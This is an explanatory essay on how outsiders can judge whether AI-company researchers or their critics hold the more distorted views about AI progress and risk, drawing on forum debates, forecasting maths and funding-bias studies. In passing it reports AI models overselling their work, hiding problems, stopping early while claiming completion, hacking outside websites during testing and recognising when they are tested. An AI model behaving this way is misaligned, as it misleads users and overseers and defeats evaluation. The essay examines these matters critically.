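# Judging from outside whether an organisation's researchers are biased, when each side accuses the other

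## The dispute and the ideas needed to follow it

Researchers at the companies that build the most capable AI systems disagree with many outside critics about how fast AI is advancing and how dangerous it is. Each group can explain the other's opinion by pointing to incentives, without engaging with the opinion itself. Company staff have salaries and colleagues that encourage a certain kind of optimism, and critics have audiences that reward alarm or doubt. Anyone who belongs to neither group has to judge whose views are more distorted, on which question and in which direction, usually without seeing inside the companies.

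A 2026 exchange on LessWrong, a web forum whose members have argued about AI risk for well over a decade, shows the difficulty. Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the "epistemics" of safety research at AI companies, meaning how people there form and test beliefs, are "extremely distorted". He wanted people to count this against the companies when deciding where to work. Gao does this kind of research himself. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes a project he led, an attempt to build language models whose internal workings people can follow. When readers asked for examples of the distortion, he listed several commercial and social pressures.

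Another member of the forum agreed with him but said that outsiders can hardly measure the distortion, and that company staff could "almost" equally accuse the forum's own community. The argument then becomes "a battle of dueling priors". A prior is the probability a person gives a claim before considering a particular piece of evidence. In such a battle, each group's starting assumptions lead it to see the other as the biased one. The commenter still guessed that distortion is much higher inside the companies, and that capable people with no commitments and plenty of time to investigate would end up agreeing, but conceded that such an investigation is very hard to carry out. Gao granted that LessWrong has distortions of its own, in roughly the opposite direction, though he thinks the forum is much closer to sane.

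A neutral observer has no reason to prefer either accusation if the two are equally good. If one is better, somebody should be able to explain why in terms that a person who shares neither side's assumptions could check.

### Who disagrees, and about what

In this report, an insider is someone who works for the organisation whose judgement is in question, usually a frontier AI company such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. An outsider judges the same questions without working there. Some outsiders are alarmed critics, who think the companies understate the danger. Others are sceptics, who think the companies exaggerate what AI can do. If an insider calls a new model both powerful and safe, sceptics will doubt that it is powerful and alarmed critics will doubt that it is safe.

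The sceptics disagree with the companies mainly about the speed of progress. *Against credulous AI hype*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes two complaints about benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. The first is that few benchmarks are backed by research showing that a high score reflects the ability people care about. The second is that the answers leak into later models' training data almost as soon as a benchmark appears, so a model may be remembering solutions rather than working them out. Both are fair objections to test scores, but the leakage objection doesn't apply to results nobody had found before, and models now produce such results. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes systems that carry out research projects and are starting to push the boundaries of science. Scepticism about speed is therefore harder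 to defend than it was when most of the evidence came from test scores.

Insiders and alarmed critics also disagree about how well aligned current models are, that is, how far the models really try to do what their developers and users ask. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, observes that many people, especially AI company employees, believe the models are well aligned. He disagrees because, in his experience, the models oversell their work, leave out problems and stop early while claiming to have finished, mostly on large or difficult tasks. One company employee, who sometimes calls current models "pretty aligned", replied on LessWrong, praising the post and disputing none of its particular claims but objecting to a "missing mood". So the two may well see the same behaviour and differ over whether "aligned" is a fair word for it. Some of what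 looks like a biased reading of the facts is probably a disagreement about how well a model must behave to count as aligned.

Opinions differ most on the chance of catastrophe. *Sympathy for both sides of the egregious misalignment debate* (Byrnes, 2026) describes two camps. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, in the first, hold that continued progress leads directly to a superintelligence that schemes against people and escapes their control, unless someone first makes a technical breakthrough. The second camp is almost everyone who works on or studies large language models. It includes many people who are not paid by any AI company, and some of its members worry a great deal about scheming. The division between more and less worried people therefore does not match the division between outsiders and insiders.

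Insiders also disagree among themselves, so there is no single, reassuring "insider view". Pachocki calls for stronger safeguards and international coordination. In *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, a researcher who has worked at OpenAI for almost five years goes further, warning that models will increasingly seem aligned when they are not, and that pacing development more carefully will not adequately limit the long-term risk. The same researcher grants that the critics of benchmarks "do have a point".

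However, alarm from inside a company does little to persuade sceptics. In *Tracing the rogue ideology of the frontier labs to their product choices*, the newsletter writer Sam (2026) discusses disclosures by OpenAI and Anthropic that their best models had hacked outside websites several times during internal cybersecurity testing. Sam says a cynic would call these admissions "PR stunts", and reports that people see the incidents either as sloppy security at the companies or as a sign that the models are close to slipping out of control. A disclosure that an alarmed critic might read as a reluctant confession can look to a sceptic like advertising for a powerful product.

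### Bias and the things that resemble it

In this report, bias means a systematic tendency to depart from the evidence in one direction. Suppose a safety researcher gets two results in a week. One suggests that the company's new model deceives its users, so she reruns the experiment three times, goes through the code and finds a flaw in the set-up. The other suggests that the model is honest, and she writes it up the same afternoon. Checking the bad result was good practice. But if she checks only the bad results for a year, she will discard the faulty experiments that make the model look bad and keep the ones that make it look good. An outside critic who picks apart every reassuring study but repeats every frightening one unchecked makes the same mistake in the other direction.

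The definition mentions the evidence and leaves out the truth. People who fit their beliefs carefully to misleading evidence end up wrong, sometimes all in the same direction, and this does not make them biased. At least four other things produce wrong or clashing opinions and are easy to confuse with bias:

- Random error. Suppose a model deceives the user in 2% of conversations of some kind, and a company samples fifty of them. The chance that the sample contains no deception at all is 0.98 to the power of 50, or about 36%, so the company could easily report a spotless record. Another fifty conversations might contain three deceptions and make the model look worse than it is.
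- Missing information. An outsider who can use only a company's public model will tend to underestimate the stronger one it has not released. Errors like this can run the same way for years. They should disappear once the outsider gets access, whereas a biased person can look straight at the new evidence and explain it away.
- A different prior. Two people read the same audit of a model, agree on how much it shows and still disagree afterwards, because one of them began with far more confidence in the company's training methods.
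- Deliberate spin. A spokesman who has read the failure reports and calls the model trustworthy anyway may have an accurate private opinion. His statements are unreliable and his judgement may be fine. "PR stunt" is an accusation of spin, and internal documents that contradict the public line would be good evidence for it.

These differences matter because people who accuse someone of bias are claiming that others may discount that person's view, since bias explains why the person holds it. If the real problem is a small sample, the remedy is more data, and if it is missing information, the remedy is access. Ignoring the person in either case would throw away whatever they do know.

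### Updating on evidence

Bayes' rule makes the difference between a prior and a bias more exact. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that a probability of 20% means odds of 1 to 4. The rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The posterior odds are the odds that a claim is true after taking the evidence into account. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false.

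Suppose an insider thinks there is a 10% chance (odds of 1 to 9) that a certain model has aims it hides from its developers, and an alarmed critic thinks there is a 50% chance (odds of 1 to 1). An audit then finds behaviour that is four times as probable if the model has hidden aims as if it doesn't. Each multiplies their odds by four, so the insider moves to 4 to 9, or about 31%, and the critic moves to 4 to 1, or 80%. Neither made a mistake, yet the gap between them grew from 40 percentage points to 49. An observer who saw only the final numbers might easily conclude that one of them had ignored the evidence.

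Bias can enter this calculation through the likelihood ratio. If the insider dislikes the audit's result and decides that an innocent model would have behaved that way just as often, the ratio drops from 4 to 1 and the insider's estimate stays at 10%. A critic who treats the same behaviour as proof might use a ratio of 100. The prior may be biased too, since it may partly reflect earlier evidence that the person read in a biased way.

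### Accuracy, lean and how to score them

A biased forecaster errs consistently in one direction, though people often use "biased" to mean very inaccurate. The difference shows up in the signed error, which is the forecast minus the outcome. Say one forecaster predicts that AI models will score 50, 60, 70 and 80 on four benchmarks, and the models score 60, 70, 80 and 90. Every signed error is −10, and so is their average, so this forecaster consistently underestimates progress. A colleague misses the same four scores by +20, −20, +20 and −20. The colleague's errors are twice as large, but they average zero and so show no bias in either direction.

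The colleague is the less accurate of the two and has no lean at all. A standard identity in statistics separates the two properties:

average squared error = (average signed error)² + variance of the errors

The steady underestimator's average squared error is 100, all from the lean, while the erratic colleague's is 400, all from scatter. A reader who needs a single forecast should use the underestimator's, and a reader who knows about the lean can improve it by adding ten points. So showing that company researchers lean one way would not show that their critics are more accurate.

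Many of the forecasts in this dispute are probabilities for events that either happen or don't, and these need other measures. One is calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match actual frequencies. If a well-calibrated person gives 70% to each of twenty claims, about fourteen come true. Someone can be well calibrated and still know very little. If 70% of the answers in a set of questions are yes, a person who gives 70% to every question is perfectly calibrated, even if they can't tell which answers are more likely to be yes.

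The Brier score also rewards telling them apart. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all the questions. The outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, and a person who answers 50% to everything always gets 0.25.

A Brier score squares each error, which removes its sign, so the score cannot show which way a forecaster leans. An insider who gave a 30% chance to a dangerous capability that did arrive and a critic who gave 70% to one that did not both score 0.49, although their signed errors are −0.7 and +0.7. Averaging signed errors is informative only if all the questions are worded so that "yes" points the same way, for instance towards faster progress. Questions about speed and questions about safety also need separate averages,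 because a person could underestimate both how capable models will become and how badly they will behave.

Even a clear average signed error does not quite prove bias, because it compares forecasts with outcomes, while the definition of bias compares beliefs with the evidence available at the time. If progress surprises everybody, everybody's errors will have the same sign. It is more informative to compare groups that answered the same questions at the same time with similar information.

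### Why waiting will not settle the largest questions

Waiting to see who was right works tolerably well as a test of bias about the speed of progress, because a forecast about next year's models can be checked next year. It works badly for catastrophe. In the worst case nobody survives to check the forecasts, and if nothing happens, the quiet years are weaker evidence than one might expect. Suppose an insider gives a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe by the end of 2030 and an alarmed critic gives 20%. If no catastrophe happens by then, the insider had given that outcome 98% and the critic 80%, a likelihood ratio of about 1.2. An observer who began with even odds between the two forecasts would then give the insider's a 55% chance of being the better one.

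If there is no disaster by the end of 2031, that would count heavily against anyone who had put the chance of one by then at 95%. It would not count against Yudkowsky and Soares, as Byrnes describes their view, if superintelligence had not yet been built, because their prediction is about what happens if progress continues that far. Responses to warnings also make the outcome harder to interpret. If governments and companies adopt the safeguards that Pachocki asks for and no disaster follows, people who were alarmed can credit the safeguards, while sceptics can say that there was never any danger.

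Alignment falls somewhere in between. The central worry in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* is that models increasingly recognise when people are testing them, so good behaviour in tests loses its value as evidence. If an honest model passes 99% of honesty tests and a dishonest one that recognises the tests passes 97%, each pass has a likelihood ratio of about 1.02, which makes it almost no evidence of honesty. *Personal Statement on AI Risk* concludes that future experiments will reveal almost nothing new about how models would behave if humans could not constrain them. That may be right about unconstrained behaviour, but the faults that Redwood Research lists turn up in ordinary work, where a user can check whether the model finished the task. Observation can therefore settle part of the argument about current models long before anyone learns who was right about catastrophe.

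## The case that company researchers are the more distorted

The argument that company researchers are the more distorted group is that working at an AI company gradually changes which ideas seem plausible to them, mostly in favour of the company's products, methods and plans. This can happen without anyone lying. Gao's list of pressures is a good place to begin, because he works under them himself and most of them would leave traces that other people could look for.

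### The pressures on Gao's list

Gao begins with the incentive staff have to improve the models' capabilities or make things the company can ship. A safety team might have to choose between reducing the number of false claims a chatbot makes and studying whether some future model could fake honesty. The first project would improve the product within months and earn the team credit across the company, while the second would improve nothing the company sells. After a few years of choosing projects like the first, the team would know a lot about the faults customers notice, and its members might come to believe that those faults are most of the problem.

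If commercial pressure biases company researchers, the bias should show in their choice of topics. Their safety work should overlap with product improvement more than outside work does, and the overlap should grow as the pressure grows. Jacob Hilton, a researcher at OpenAI from 2018 to 2023, suggests that the pressure has grown. He told the news site Transformer, for *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, that he was "relatively well-insulated" from the commercial side, and that trying to stay insulated now is probably somewhat different.

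Gao also describes an incentive not to think too hard about how a working approach might eventually fail. Developers often train models by having people, or other models, grade the models' answers, which works as long as the graders can spot a bad answer. A researcher whose method has just halved the rate of deception has good reason to publish, but little reason to spend three months working out how capable a model would have to be to fool the graders. This would leave researchers too confident that present success will carry over to much stronger models. One could look for this bias by comparing how often company papers and independent papers on the same methods state the conditions under which those methods are expected to fail.

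Identifying with the company's success is harder to resist, because people can do it for moral reasons. Gao describes this as the belief that "making the company go faster and win is good", and he thinks Anthropic is especially prone to it. Staff who believe their employer is more careful than its rivals can reason that its lead makes the world safer. A result that delays a release then looks bad for safety as well as for revenue, so they want stronger evidence before accepting it. They may be right about their employer, but if the belief distorts their judgement, we would expect them to excuse behaviour in its models that they would condemn in a competitor's. An experimenter could test this by showing them records of misbehaviour with the developers' names swapped.

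Gao also says company staff have a much stronger bias towards trusting what they see over abstract arguments. Someone who has spent years with models that mostly follow instructions will struggle to take seriously a danger that, according to those who warn of it, stays hidden until models are far more capable. Such a person would probably change their mind a lot after a vivid incident but very little after a good argument that such incidents are coming. It's less clear that this is a distortion, because engineers have decent reasons to distrust long chains of argument, and Gao himself thinks people on LessWrong would benefit from a little more of this habit.

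Gao also lists a subtler pressure, against ambitious research. People at a large company tend to explain the good they do as a tiny improvement to something huge. A researcher who makes a very popular model slightly more honest can point to millions of better conversations, and a risky attempt at a new approach looks self-indulgent by comparison. Gao thinks the combined effect of the pressures on his list is already visible in what typical company staff fail to predict, which forecasting records can test.

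### Secret knowledge

Gao's remaining complaint is that insiders overrate what people inside the companies know and underrate work done elsewhere. A commenter on LessWrong compared this with a warning that Daniel Ellsberg gave Henry Kissinger in late 1968, when Kissinger was about to enter government and receive clearances above top secret. Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, had worked on Vietnam for the Pentagon and the research organisation RAND. Mother Jones' *Daniel Ellsberg on the Limits of Knowledge* (2010) reproduces the passage from Ellsberg's memoir, *Secrets*.

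Ellsberg said the new information would exhilarate Kissinger, and then make him feel like a fool for having written about these subjects without it. After about two weeks, he would forget ever having lacked the information and would think everyone else a fool. It would take him two or three years to notice how often the secret material was wrong or incomplete. In the meantime he would find it very hard to learn from anyone without clearances, because he would keep asking himself what advice they would give if they knew what he knew. Ellsberg said that people tire of that exercise and stop listening, and that he had seen it happen to his superiors, his colleagues and himself.

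Ellsberg published this account himself, more than thirty years after the meeting. The memoir's reviewer in The Nation (*Who Will Tell the People?*) thought his understanding of his relations with others "at least open to question". Still, the mechanism is plausible whatever he said to Kissinger. A participant in the LessWrong exchange wrote that the description matched their experience, and that the vast majority of staff at AI companies have been there for less than the two or three years Ellsberg thought people need.

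AI companies use new models internally before releasing them, so an outside critic is usually discussing an older one. Insiders can easily reply that the critic hasn't seen the new model, and sometimes that reply is fair. To test whether insiders overuse it, someone could list the objections they dismissed this way and, after the release, count how many no longer apply. If the unreleased models behave worse than the released one, staff who work with both may also tend to find the released one well behaved by comparison, while its users compare it with what they asked for.

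### Money, friends and Carlsmith's precautions

Outsiders usually mention money first. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) put Anthropic's value at $965 billion in June, when the company had just filed confidentially to go public. A researcher who holds $2 million in shares and finds a fault that would take 5% off the company's value stands to lose $100,000 if the fault becomes known. Owning shares therefore gives researchers a clear incentive to judge a model fit to release, but its effect on warnings about AI in general is much less clear. Within days of filing, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from a slowdown if its global peers agreed and somebody could enforce it. As Bloomberg noted, critics have long accused the company of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by calling them dangerous.

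The philosopher Joe Carlsmith wrote about several of these pressures before he had experienced them. He had studied AI risk for about seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, and in November 2025 he joined Anthropic to help design the character of its model, Claude. In *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025), he conceded that the company might be an echo chamber and that people are "quite epistemically permeable" and absorb the views around them. He also conceded that a large salary and shares could distort his views and behaviour. He expected confidentiality and informal pressure to place some limits on what he could say in public.

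He took fairly concrete precautions. He had already published his main views on AI, and he planned to keep in touch with people who hold a variety of others. He also planned to arrange his finances so that he would be comfortable if he left or if Anthropic's shares lost value. He and the company agreed that he would need its approval only for public writing about his work there, and that he could write freely about everything else as long as he made clear he spoke for himself. He would treat being unable to write as he wanted as a strong reason to leave. But he declined to promise that his views would never move towards those of his new colleagues, because he saw no strong enough reason to mistrust his future conclusions in advance.

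A reader asked Carlsmith why he would take shares, given that he might have to judge whether Claude was safe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real and that refusing the shares would do much to remove it. He chose to accept them for now, citing what he could donate as well as his own security and family, and said he might give them up later. He has therefore postponed the most direct safeguard. This doesn't show that the shares affect his thinking, but an outsider has to take his word that they don't.

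In the same discussion, an Anthropic employee with shares argued that critics worry about the wrong thing. The employee could not remember ever thinking about the shares' value while arguing internally for something commercially costly, and estimated that a choice such as whether to live in Berkeley or San Francisco affects people's outlook at least ten times as much. Another reader replied that people are unaware of many influences on their decisions, and the employee agreed. The employee also listed other sources of bias: a stable, high-status job, the wish not to hurt people's feelings, and the pleasure of being in the know.

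If the employee is right, selling the shares wouldn't help much, because the friendships would remain. The better people know and like their colleagues, the harder they find it to believe that the work they all do is harmful. This affection could influence smaller judgements, such as whether a manager's reason for skipping a test was good enough, even if it doesn't change anyone's estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Outsiders who collaborate with company staff can be influenced in the same way, though they mostly deal with safety researchers, whose work critics rarely object to.

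### Measured effects of funding

The best evidence that industry money does shift what researchers report comes from medicine, where analysts can compare large numbers of similar studies. Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers in *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), a review for Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence. Each paper compared drug or device studies sponsored by manufacturers with studies that had other sponsors.

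Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent ones to report that the product worked (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37). If half of the independent studies favoured a product, about 64% of the sponsored ones would. Sponsored studies were also 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Their conclusions were 0.83 times as likely to agree with their own results, which suggests that some of the slant arises when authors interpret their data. Standard checks for poor methods did not explain the gap, because sponsored studies did about as well as the others on most of them and better on blinding (hiding who receives which treatment). Lundh and colleagues rated the evidence on results as moderate in quality and the evidence on conclusions as low.

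Some later trials fit the pattern. Siena and colleagues (2023), in *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials*, found that the results favoured the sponsor in 279 of 303 trials with only industry funding (92%) and in 85 of 106 with mixed funding (80%). *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes*, a review of 67 trials of infant formula with added bacteria or fibres, found no significant link between funding and conclusion. Conclusions were positive in 32 of the 40 industry trials (80%) and in 7 of the 11 that declared other funding (64%). The ratio of about 1.26 is almost the same as the one for results in the Cochrane review, but eleven trials are far too few to tell an effect of that size from chance.

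Funding can matter much more when authors have more room for judgement. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles in *Why Review Articles on the Health Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions* (1998). Of the 31 reviews whose authors had links to the tobacco industry, 29 (94%) concluded that passive smoking is not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75 (13%). After adjusting for quality, peer review, topic and year, Barnes and Bero found that industry affiliation was the only factor associated with that conclusion.

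Passive smoking is harmful, so these figures give an idea of how much evidence an affiliated author's reassurance provided. Even if every one of those authors would have written "not harmful" had that been true, the likelihood ratio is only 100 to 94, or about 1.06, so the reassurance should hardly have changed what a reader believed.

### How far the comparison with medicine holds

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) applies the tobacco comparison to AI, arguing that an industry facing regulation gains from casting doubt on risks. As an example, it gives an article on AI policy in which five of the seventeen authors had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies. Conflicts of interest are common. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined 58,687 papers on natural language processing, the field that language models come from,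 and found at least one author from industry on 27.65% of them overall and on more than a third of those from 2024. It adds that having a conflict of interest does not mean a person acts on it.

The existence of those ties doesn't show whether they change what the papers conclude. *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science* explains that sponsorship is relatively easy to study in medicine because most trial reports declare their funding and trials within an area are often uniform enough to pool. AI safety research has no such standard trial. One team measures deception in a chatbot and another looks for hidden aims in an experimental model, so there is no obvious way to count "favourable" results in papers with and without company ties. Independent researchers can also test an approved drug themselves, but they often can't get the unreleased model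 that a company has studied, which makes bias harder to correct as well as to measure.

Studies of AI research have therefore mostly measured topics and influence. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact, Greater Insularity* (2025) also reports that the funded papers have a stronger preference for citing recent work. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) compares papers from companies and universities, and concludes that business incentives increasingly shape what companies study. Only 4% of the company papers dealt with high-stakes areas such as persuasion and misinformation, but the figure for university papers was only 6%, so commercial incentives can explain at most a small part of the neglect.

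Social media research is a closer parallel than drug trials because it also depends on companies for data. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) checked 295 articles in leading journals for recent funding from, collaboration with or employment by Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. They found such ties for 49% of the articles, but only 20% disclosed any. Ties were unusually common in research on why users share misinformation and unusually rare in research on the dynamics of the platforms themselves, which is more likely to reveal that the product causes harm. The pull towards product work that Gao describes would produce a similar pattern in AI safety.

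The size of the effect is unknown. It might be larger than Cochrane's 1.27, because judging whether a model is aligned leaves more room for interpretation than counting recoveries in a drug trial. But there is also reason to expect less distortion than in tobacco research, because AI companies employ many people who warn about the dangers of AI, while tobacco companies chose and paid people to dispute the dangers of smoking.

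### Do companies change people, or attract them?

Those warnings fit poorly with the simplest version of the case, in which salaries and shares make staff think AI is safe. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, he said that the people developing the technology "earnestly believe" it might wipe out humanity by the end of 2030. Evan Hubinger, who still worked there, replied that he and others at the company do worry about this, and that he puts the chance above 10% within the next decade (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). When Carlsmith joined the company, he too gave a double-digit probability, and he wrote that no company, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely.

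Defenders of the case can answer that the distortion affects narrower beliefs, such as the belief that one's own employer should be the one to take the risk. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team until February 2026, wrote in a resignation letter quoted in Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026) that he had repeatedly seen how hard it is "to truly let our values govern our actions". His remark fits this answer, although it describes conduct more than belief. Narrowing the claim also makes it harder to refute, so defenders should say in advance which beliefs they mean.

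If company staff differ from outsiders, the cause may be a selection effect, meaning that the difference comes from who joins and leaves rather than from the company changing anyone's views. People who trust the company's methods are more likely to apply, and people who stop trusting them are more likely to leave. Suppose 40 members of a team of 100 are alarmed, and 20 of them leave along with 5 of the others. The alarmed share falls from 40% to 27% (20 of 75), though nobody has changed their mind. Bak-Coleman and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty in their own field, where industry ties might shift scientists' priorities, or companies might support scientists whose priorities already suit them.

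If a company hires only people who trust its methods, their agreement is weak evidence about the methods, however honestly each of them reasons. But Gao was advising people on where to work, and for them it matters whether selection alone explains the agreement. If it does, a worried researcher can join the company and stay worried.

The way to find out is to follow the same people over time. Bosten and Kleinberg propose a similar study of publications, comparing researchers' output and practices before and after they become affiliated with industry. To study beliefs, one would collect statements people made before, during and after their employment, and have readers who don't know the dates or employers score them. One would also need a comparison group, ideally people who declined similar offers, because new evidence changes everyone's beliefs. Say the joiners' average estimate of the probability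 of catastrophe falls from 30% to 20% over two years, while the decliners' falls from 32% to 28%. The two-point gap at the start is due to selection. Four points of the joiners' ten-point fall match the general trend, and the other six are due to the job, assuming the two groups' estimates would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

Those six points still might not reflect bias, since staff also learn things inside the company. Statements that staff make after leaving help separate the two explanations, because people keep most of what they learned but escape at least some of the pressure.

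| Explanation | Before joining | During employment | After leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | Joiners already differ from decliners | The gap stays the same | The gap stays the same |
| Inside information | Little difference | Views move | Views mostly stay where they moved |
| Pressure on belief | Little difference | Views move | Views drift back, perhaps slowly |
| Pressure on speech | Little difference | Public statements move, private ones don't | Public statements return |

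Departures are hard to interpret. People who resign in protest are a biased sample of former staff, and they may exaggerate their change of heart to justify leaving. One LessWrong commenter described a friend who concluded that their work at OpenAI was good for alignment, then quit, and months later was horrified by concerns they had earlier dismissed. It looks like the job had influenced the friend's beliefs, but this is a second-hand account of one person. Staff who leave because a contract ends or a partner moves would be better evidence. Public silence is also a poor guide. Carlsmith notes that Anthropic used to have secret agreements forbidding former staff to disparage it, which it has since dropped.

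Carlsmith has at least left an unusually good record of his views from before he joined Anthropic. He recorded his estimate of the danger, his doubts about every company's plans, and his impression that he worried more about misalignment than the typical Anthropic employee did. He had also heard that Anthropic's culture suffers from groupthink and overconfidence about how far it would put safety first, and he said he would see what he thought once he worked there. A few dozen statements as detailed as his, half of them from people who turned the job down, would be enough to start the comparison.

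## The case that outside critics are the more distorted

Few outside critics would lose money if an AI company failed, but many have careers, friends and reputations that depend on being right about AI. An alarmed critic who decided the danger was slight would have to find other work, and a sceptic who decided the companies were right about progress would have to take back years of published writing. Critics also spend less time with the newest models than company staff do, so their mistaken beliefs about those models can last longer.

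### Who becomes an alarmed critic

People often go into AI safety because they are worried about AI. Transformer reports that many prominent researchers credit Yudkowsky's writings, including his Harry Potter fan fiction, with helping them decide to join the field. People who read the same essays and find them unconvincing mostly work in other fields, so AI safety would be full of worried people even if the essays were weak. The same selection effect, working in the opposite direction, makes agreement among company staff poor evidence. Shared reading also makes critics less independent of one another. If a hundred people took their view from the same three essays, someone who has read those essays learns little more from the fact that a hundred people agree.

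O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026), in *What are AI researchers worried about?*, give some idea of how unusual the critics' priorities are. In the summer of 2024 they emailed 99,516 people who had published AI papers and received 4,260 usable responses, 77% of them from people at universities or research organisations. The survey included an open-ended question, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Of the 3,718 answers, 3.4% mentioned existential risk, the risk that AI causes human extinction or some other irreversible catastrophe. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%).

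It's easy to read too much into the 3%. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 10% but expects mass unemployment sooner could well have answered "jobs". The team also counted "alignment and control" as a separate worry, at 4.0%. Adding the two would give up to 7.4%, slightly more than jobs (7.1%). Only 7.6% of the people invited started the survey, and it predates the models of the past two years.

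The wording of survey questions matters too. O'Donovan and colleagues criticise an earlier survey of 2,778 researchers, run by an organisation that focuses on existential risk, for asking respondents to put a probability on human extinction. That question prompts people to think about extinction, but O'Donovan and colleagues' own question, which asks for a single greatest worry, leaves out most people's second and third worries. Each team's wording suits its own emphasis. Still, if so few AI researchers worry most about extinction, a community in which nearly everyone does is a very unusual sample of them.

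### Money, friends and few referees

Much of the field's money comes from one grant-maker, Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy. Transformer reports that it has given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the arrival of very powerful AI. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder, which makes the site's criticism of the community Coefficient supports a little more credible. A non-profit that studies deceptive models will probably win its next grant more easily if models do turn out to deceive people. But the funding doesn't only encourage alarm. Some alarmed critics complain that the same grant-maker is too close to Anthropic and reluctant to fund anyone who wants to stop the companies.

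Friendships can also bias researchers in both directions. According to Transformer, it would be hard to find a safety researcher in the San Francisco Bay Area without close friends, colleagues or lovers in their own office or at a frontier company. Such a researcher might go easy on a company because a friend works there, and also hold on to a frightening belief because all their friends share it.

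Sincere concern can distort judgement even without influence from funders or friends. *What just happened?*, an essay on how the field chooses its research, argues that a strong emotional drive to have an impact can lead people to dwell on possible futures in which their own work matters. The essay treats AI companies as an especially bad case, but the point applies at least as well to someone who gave up another career to work on preventing extinction.

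Peer review might catch some of these errors, but alarmed researchers often skip it. Journals and conferences are slow, and people who expect superintelligence within a few years don't want to wait. David Krueger, an AI professor at the University of Montreal, asked safety researchers outside universities why they avoided the usual venues. One reason they gave was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

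Transformer also quotes researchers who compare current studies of scheming AI with the ape language research of fifty years ago. They warn that worried people may read too much into apparently rogue behaviour, and they point out that a small, close-knit group writes most of the papers. They take the risk seriously and want better evidence for it. People within AI safety have made similar complaints. In interviews for *Big Picture AI Safety* (2024), the mistakes participants most often attributed to their own movement included overreliance on theory, insularity and too little independent thought, though they reached no consensus.

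### Shlegeris's argument for working with companies

In *An epistemic advantage of working as a moderate*, Buck Shlegeris (2025) argues that critics think better when they have to persuade people who know the subject. Shlegeris works at Redwood Research, a safety non-profit, and is very worried about AI. He calls people who campaign for costly restrictions, such as a pause in AI development, "radicals", and people like him, who look for fairly cheap safety measures that companies might adopt, "moderates".

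A moderate spends a lot of time with company staff, who will notice if he bluffs. They attack particular steps in his argument, so he can look for better evidence, and sometimes they teach him something. He also makes specific requests, so he can see whether anyone acts on them. Radicals mostly address politicians and the public, who know less about AI, give the subject little time and need something to catch their attention. A radical who gets a technical point wrong may therefore repeat the mistake for years, because few people in the audience could correct it. Shlegeris thinks the effect is "pretty big", and says that radicals often seem to him sloppy and cut off from reality.

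But his argument doesn't favour the companies' own researchers. He works outside the companies and believes that working inside them poses substantial risks to a person's judgement. He also says that moderates' better habits of thought are not a strong reason to believe they have the right overall strategy.

One reader objected that almost every benefit on the list would apply even more to a physicist. The benefits might come from choosing questions because they are easier to answer. It's easier to find out whether a company will adopt a monitoring tool than whether governments could agree to stop a race. Another reader pointed out that company staff correct a visitor according to their own worldview, challenging the assumptions they reject but not the ones they share, so a moderate could gradually pick up their blind spots along with their knowledge.

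Yudkowsky replied that moderates tend to be people who believe moderate-sounding things. His two examples were an Open Philanthropy forecast with a median date of 2050 for human-level AI and Carlsmith's early estimate of a 5% risk of catastrophe. He misdated the first and misreported part of the second, and he accepted other readers' corrections. So a radical can get informed criticism too, if he argues in front of people who have read the reports.

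The reply most relevant to company researchers is about demands for rigour. A reader described a conversation in which a critic claims that superintelligence could cause human extinction. Nobody can run the experiment, so the claim rests on a broad argument. An engineer finds a detail that the critic hasn't justified. The critic thinks the detail makes no difference and that getting every such detail right might take a decade. The engineer decides that the critic doesn't know the subject and returns to narrower questions. The largest question then gets no attention, although the engineer hasn't refuted the argument.

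Whether the engineer or the critic is being unreasonable depends on how much the disputed detail affects the conclusion. Suppose the argument needs five steps, and the critic gives each an 80% chance of being true if the earlier ones are. The conclusion then has a probability of about 33%. If the engineer shows that one step has only a 60% chance, the probability falls to about 25%, which is still a dreadful risk. If that step has only a 5% chance, it falls to about 2%. An engineer who stops listening after finding any flaw would miss this difference, as would a critic who dismisses every flaw. Another reader thought the critic's mistake was the common one on LessWrong, where people who like abstract arguments often ignore details that matter.

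### What sceptics have invested

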